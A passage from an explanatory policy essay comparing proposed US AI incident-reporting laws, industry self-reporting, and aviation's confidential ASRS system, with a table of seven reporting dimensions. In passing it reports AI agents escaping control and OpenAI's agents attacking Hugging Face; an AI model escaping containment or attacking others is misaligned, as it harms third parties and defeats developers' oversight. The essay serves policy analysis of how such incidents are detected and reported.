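High penalties therefore discourage companies from hiding incidents but give them more reason not to look for them. The FRONTIER Act would partly solve this for the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have to hire a licensed verifier to assess, among other things, whether their monitoring is adequate. Moran's bill has no such requirement, though the Commerce Department could inspect records and issue subpoenas.

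The paperwork should be cheap for a company of that size, because both bills allow developers to file what they know and add details later. Duplication is a better objection. Wei and Heim cite a count of at least 45 federal requirements to report cybersecurity incidents, spread across 22 agencies and sometimes overlapping. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Obernolte's office similarly argues for a uniform standard, warning of a patchwork of state rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. But according to Broadband Breakfast, $561 billion of that is tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate also covers state AI laws of every kind, so it can't be used to work out the cost of filing an incident report.

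Developers also have legitimate reasons to keep some details secret. A full account of how an agent escaped could help an attacker or reveal a trade secret. This is a good argument for confidential reports, but not for withholding totals, since no one could learn how to repeat the escape from a quarterly count.

### Should near misses be voluntary?

The industry's own position is compatible with mandatory reporting. The Frontier Model Forum is a trade body whose members include Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Under its May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a developer would formally notify the government of an incident that meets a defined threshold. Companies would generally share near misses and early warning signs with each other voluntarily.

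The Forum argues that broad duties would bring regulators so many reports that they might miss the serious ones. It also argues that companies would tell one another less if sharing a concern could trigger a duty to report it or expose them to a lawsuit. The Forum therefore recommends precise definitions, written with advice from the companies that must follow them, and deadlines that do not assume a company has already found the cause of an incident.

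In March 2025 the Forum's members agreed to exchange information about weaknesses in models, threats to models and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security. The Forum calls the first year's results promising and credits the exchange with concrete improvements at member companies, but gives no figures for how much the companies shared or what changed.

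The warning about a flood of reports is well founded, as Amazon's million false alarms about child abuse material showed, and it applies to the first item on Moran's list. The proposed boundary is less convincing. Most of what happened at OpenAI before July 2026 was an early warning sign, so it would have belonged in the voluntary channel. Hugging Face was not on the Forum's list of members, so even if members had shared those signs promptly, the company might not have been warned that OpenAI's agents were about to attack.

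Companies also have an interest in deciding what counts as serious. The Forum is right that they understand the systems best, but loose wording can also benefit them. Wei and Heim describe how carmakers exploited unclear federal rules on handing over documents about safety defects. The carmakers denied that defects existed or that the problems affected safety, and one later recalled its cars for the same fault.

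CSET proposed three reporting channels in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*. Companies would have to report certain incidents, individuals and organisations could report others voluntarily, and the public, journalists and watchdog groups would have a simple way to report what they saw. All three channels would use a standard classification. A central authority would set minimum requirements, which individual agencies would adapt, and an independent agency would investigate the most serious cases.

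Both proposals combine compulsory and voluntary reports, but they differ mainly in who else can contribute. The Forum's sharing agreement operates among developers, although the Forum hopes to bring in governments, while CSET wants reports to reach an independent outside body. This difference matters most for harms the developer cannot see. After a damaging conversation with a chatbot, for example, the user's family may be the only people who know what happened next. The FRONTIER Act would adopt a small part of CSET's idea by letting members of the public confidentially report critical safety incidents, though few such incidents would be visible to them.

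Instead of requiring a separate report for each frequent near miss, a law could require developers to report a quarterly total and their number of runs, and to write up only the most serious cases. This would avoid most of the excess of reports the Forum fears and would produce a near-miss rate, but neither bill includes it.

### What nine industries do

Wei and Heim presented their study at the 2026 conference of AAAI, an association of AI researchers. They looked at nine American industries with established reporting systems: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They used the literature on these industries and on AI governance to identify seven dimensions along which reporting systems differ, then classified selected systems from each industry.

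The table applies the seven dimensions to the two bills, which came later, and to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which lets pilots and other aviation workers report errors and hazards.

| Dimension | Moran's bill | FRONTIER Act | ASRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal: learning or accountability | Mainly learning | Both | Learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Developers, to the Commerce Department | Developers and the public, to the Commerce Department | Aviation workers, to NASA |
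| Type of incident: safety, security or rights | Safety and security | Safety and security | Safety |
| How far the risk has gone | From dangerous capability to harm | From loss of control to harm | Mainly hazards and near misses |
| Enforcement: mandatory or voluntary | Mandatory | Mandatory for developers | Voluntary |
| Reporter's identity | Confidential | Confidential | Removed from the report |
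| What happens next | Sharing within government | Aggregated report; possible regulatory action | Feedback on hazards |

The first dimension influences most of the others. A system for learning needs people to admit mistakes, which they are less likely to do if whoever receives their reports can fine them. The study found that systems rarely pursue both learning and accountability, and suggests that a government wanting both may need more than one system. Under the FRONTIER Act, the official who receives incident reports would also license the verifiers, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model, with penalties of up to $10 million a day for disobeying. This arrangement suits accountability but is likely to discourage people from admitting near misses.

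In these industries, reports of severe harm are commonly compulsory and go to a regulator, while near-miss reporting is usually voluntary. Near misses are worth collecting because they provide many more incidents to learn from. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1 per cent caused major harm.

These lessons describe common practice and do not prove that it works. Wei and Heim chose industries with robust systems, so their sample is weak evidence of how often such systems fail. They did not weigh costs against benefits, and acknowledge that other forms of oversight might do better. They also excluded security incidents, in which outsiders attack an AI system, although both bills address stolen weights.

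### Aviation's confidential reports

Commentators on AI often recommend ASRS as a model. Suppose a pilot descends to the wrong altitude, notices in time and corrects the mistake. Nobody is hurt, and perhaps nobody else knows. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates pilots and can penalise them, so the pilot has a good reason to keep quiet. ASRS removes much of that reason in four steps:

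1. The pilot sends the report to NASA, which does not regulate airlines.
2. NASA removes the details that identify the pilot.
3. The FAA may not use the report to take action against the pilot, with certain exceptions.
4. NASA uses the reports to warn the industry about hazards.

ASRS received more than 2 million reports between its start in 1975 and 2023, or roughly 40,000 a year. According to Wei and Heim, it has uncovered information that no other source contained. But it does not produce a harm metric, because pilots choose whether to report.

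ASRS also supplements mandatory reporting rather than replacing it. Airlines must separately report certain accidents and collisions to the FAA, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which has no regulatory powers, investigates them. ASRS provides a protected channel for reporting events that would otherwise remain secret.

The Federal Railroad Administration's copy of the system largely failed. NASA ran this version too, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some later left because they considered it ineffective. A neutral recipient and a promise of confidentiality were not enough to persuade most companies to join.

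For AI, the neutral recipient would be the easiest feature to copy. According to House Science Committee Republicans' summary of *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, this separate bill would set up a voluntary programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), with a national database of AI flaws and failures. NIST resembles NASA in that it does not police the developers who would report to it; it writes technical standards. However, it is part of the Commerce Department, which would enforce both of the mandatory bills, so developers would need firm rules about who could see their reports.

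Removing names would work much less well for AI than for aviation. NASA's method depends on there being many possible reporters. An altitude error could have happened on any of thousands of flights, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, so a description of the model, the test and the fault could easily identify the company to its competitors. An AI version would have to publish less about each event, which would make the warnings less useful.

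Competition creates a related difficulty. Wei and Heim point out that AI developers have been reluctant to share technical details that others would need in order to learn from an incident. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement shows that rivals can share some safety information, but within a small group and on terms they set themselves.

Congress should be most careful about copying ASRS's protection from penalties. ASRS protects an individual, such as a pilot, who made a mistake, while the airline still has to report serious accidents. Moran's bill would give similar protection to the company that built the model and chose its safeguards. An engineer who sees an agent escape is closer to the pilot than the company is. Wei and Heim note that unions help run another of the FAA's voluntary reporting programmes, but AI companies have almost no unions, so engineers would depend more on legal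 protection. The FRONTIER Act would let them report confidentially as members of the public, but it contains no protection against employer retaliation.

The small number of developers does have one advantage. The rail programme had to persuade hundreds of companies to join, whereas six signed the White House accord. Those six could make confidential near-miss reporting to a neutral body a condition of their pledge, without waiting for Congress. They could also give that body their run counts, so that it could publish a combined rate without identifying any company.
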